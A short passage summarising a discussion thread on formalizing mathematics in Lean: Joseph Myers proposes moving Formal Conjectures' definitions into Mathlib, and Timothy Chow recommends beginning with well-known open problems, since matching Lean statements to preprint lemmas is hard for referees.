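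People who agree on a formal statement must also agree on the definitions it uses. In the thread Rute had started, Joseph Myers pointed out that Formal Conjectures then contained more than 4,000 lines of definitions and supporting results that Mathlib lacked. He wanted to move the generally useful ones into Mathlib, with enough theorems about each definition to show that it means what its author intended.

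Timothy Chow recommended starting with well-known open problems, where many people can examine one statement in advance. He thought a lemma in an ordinary preprint was a considerably harder case, even with a cooperative author, because an average referee would struggle to confirm that the Lean theorem matches the written one.
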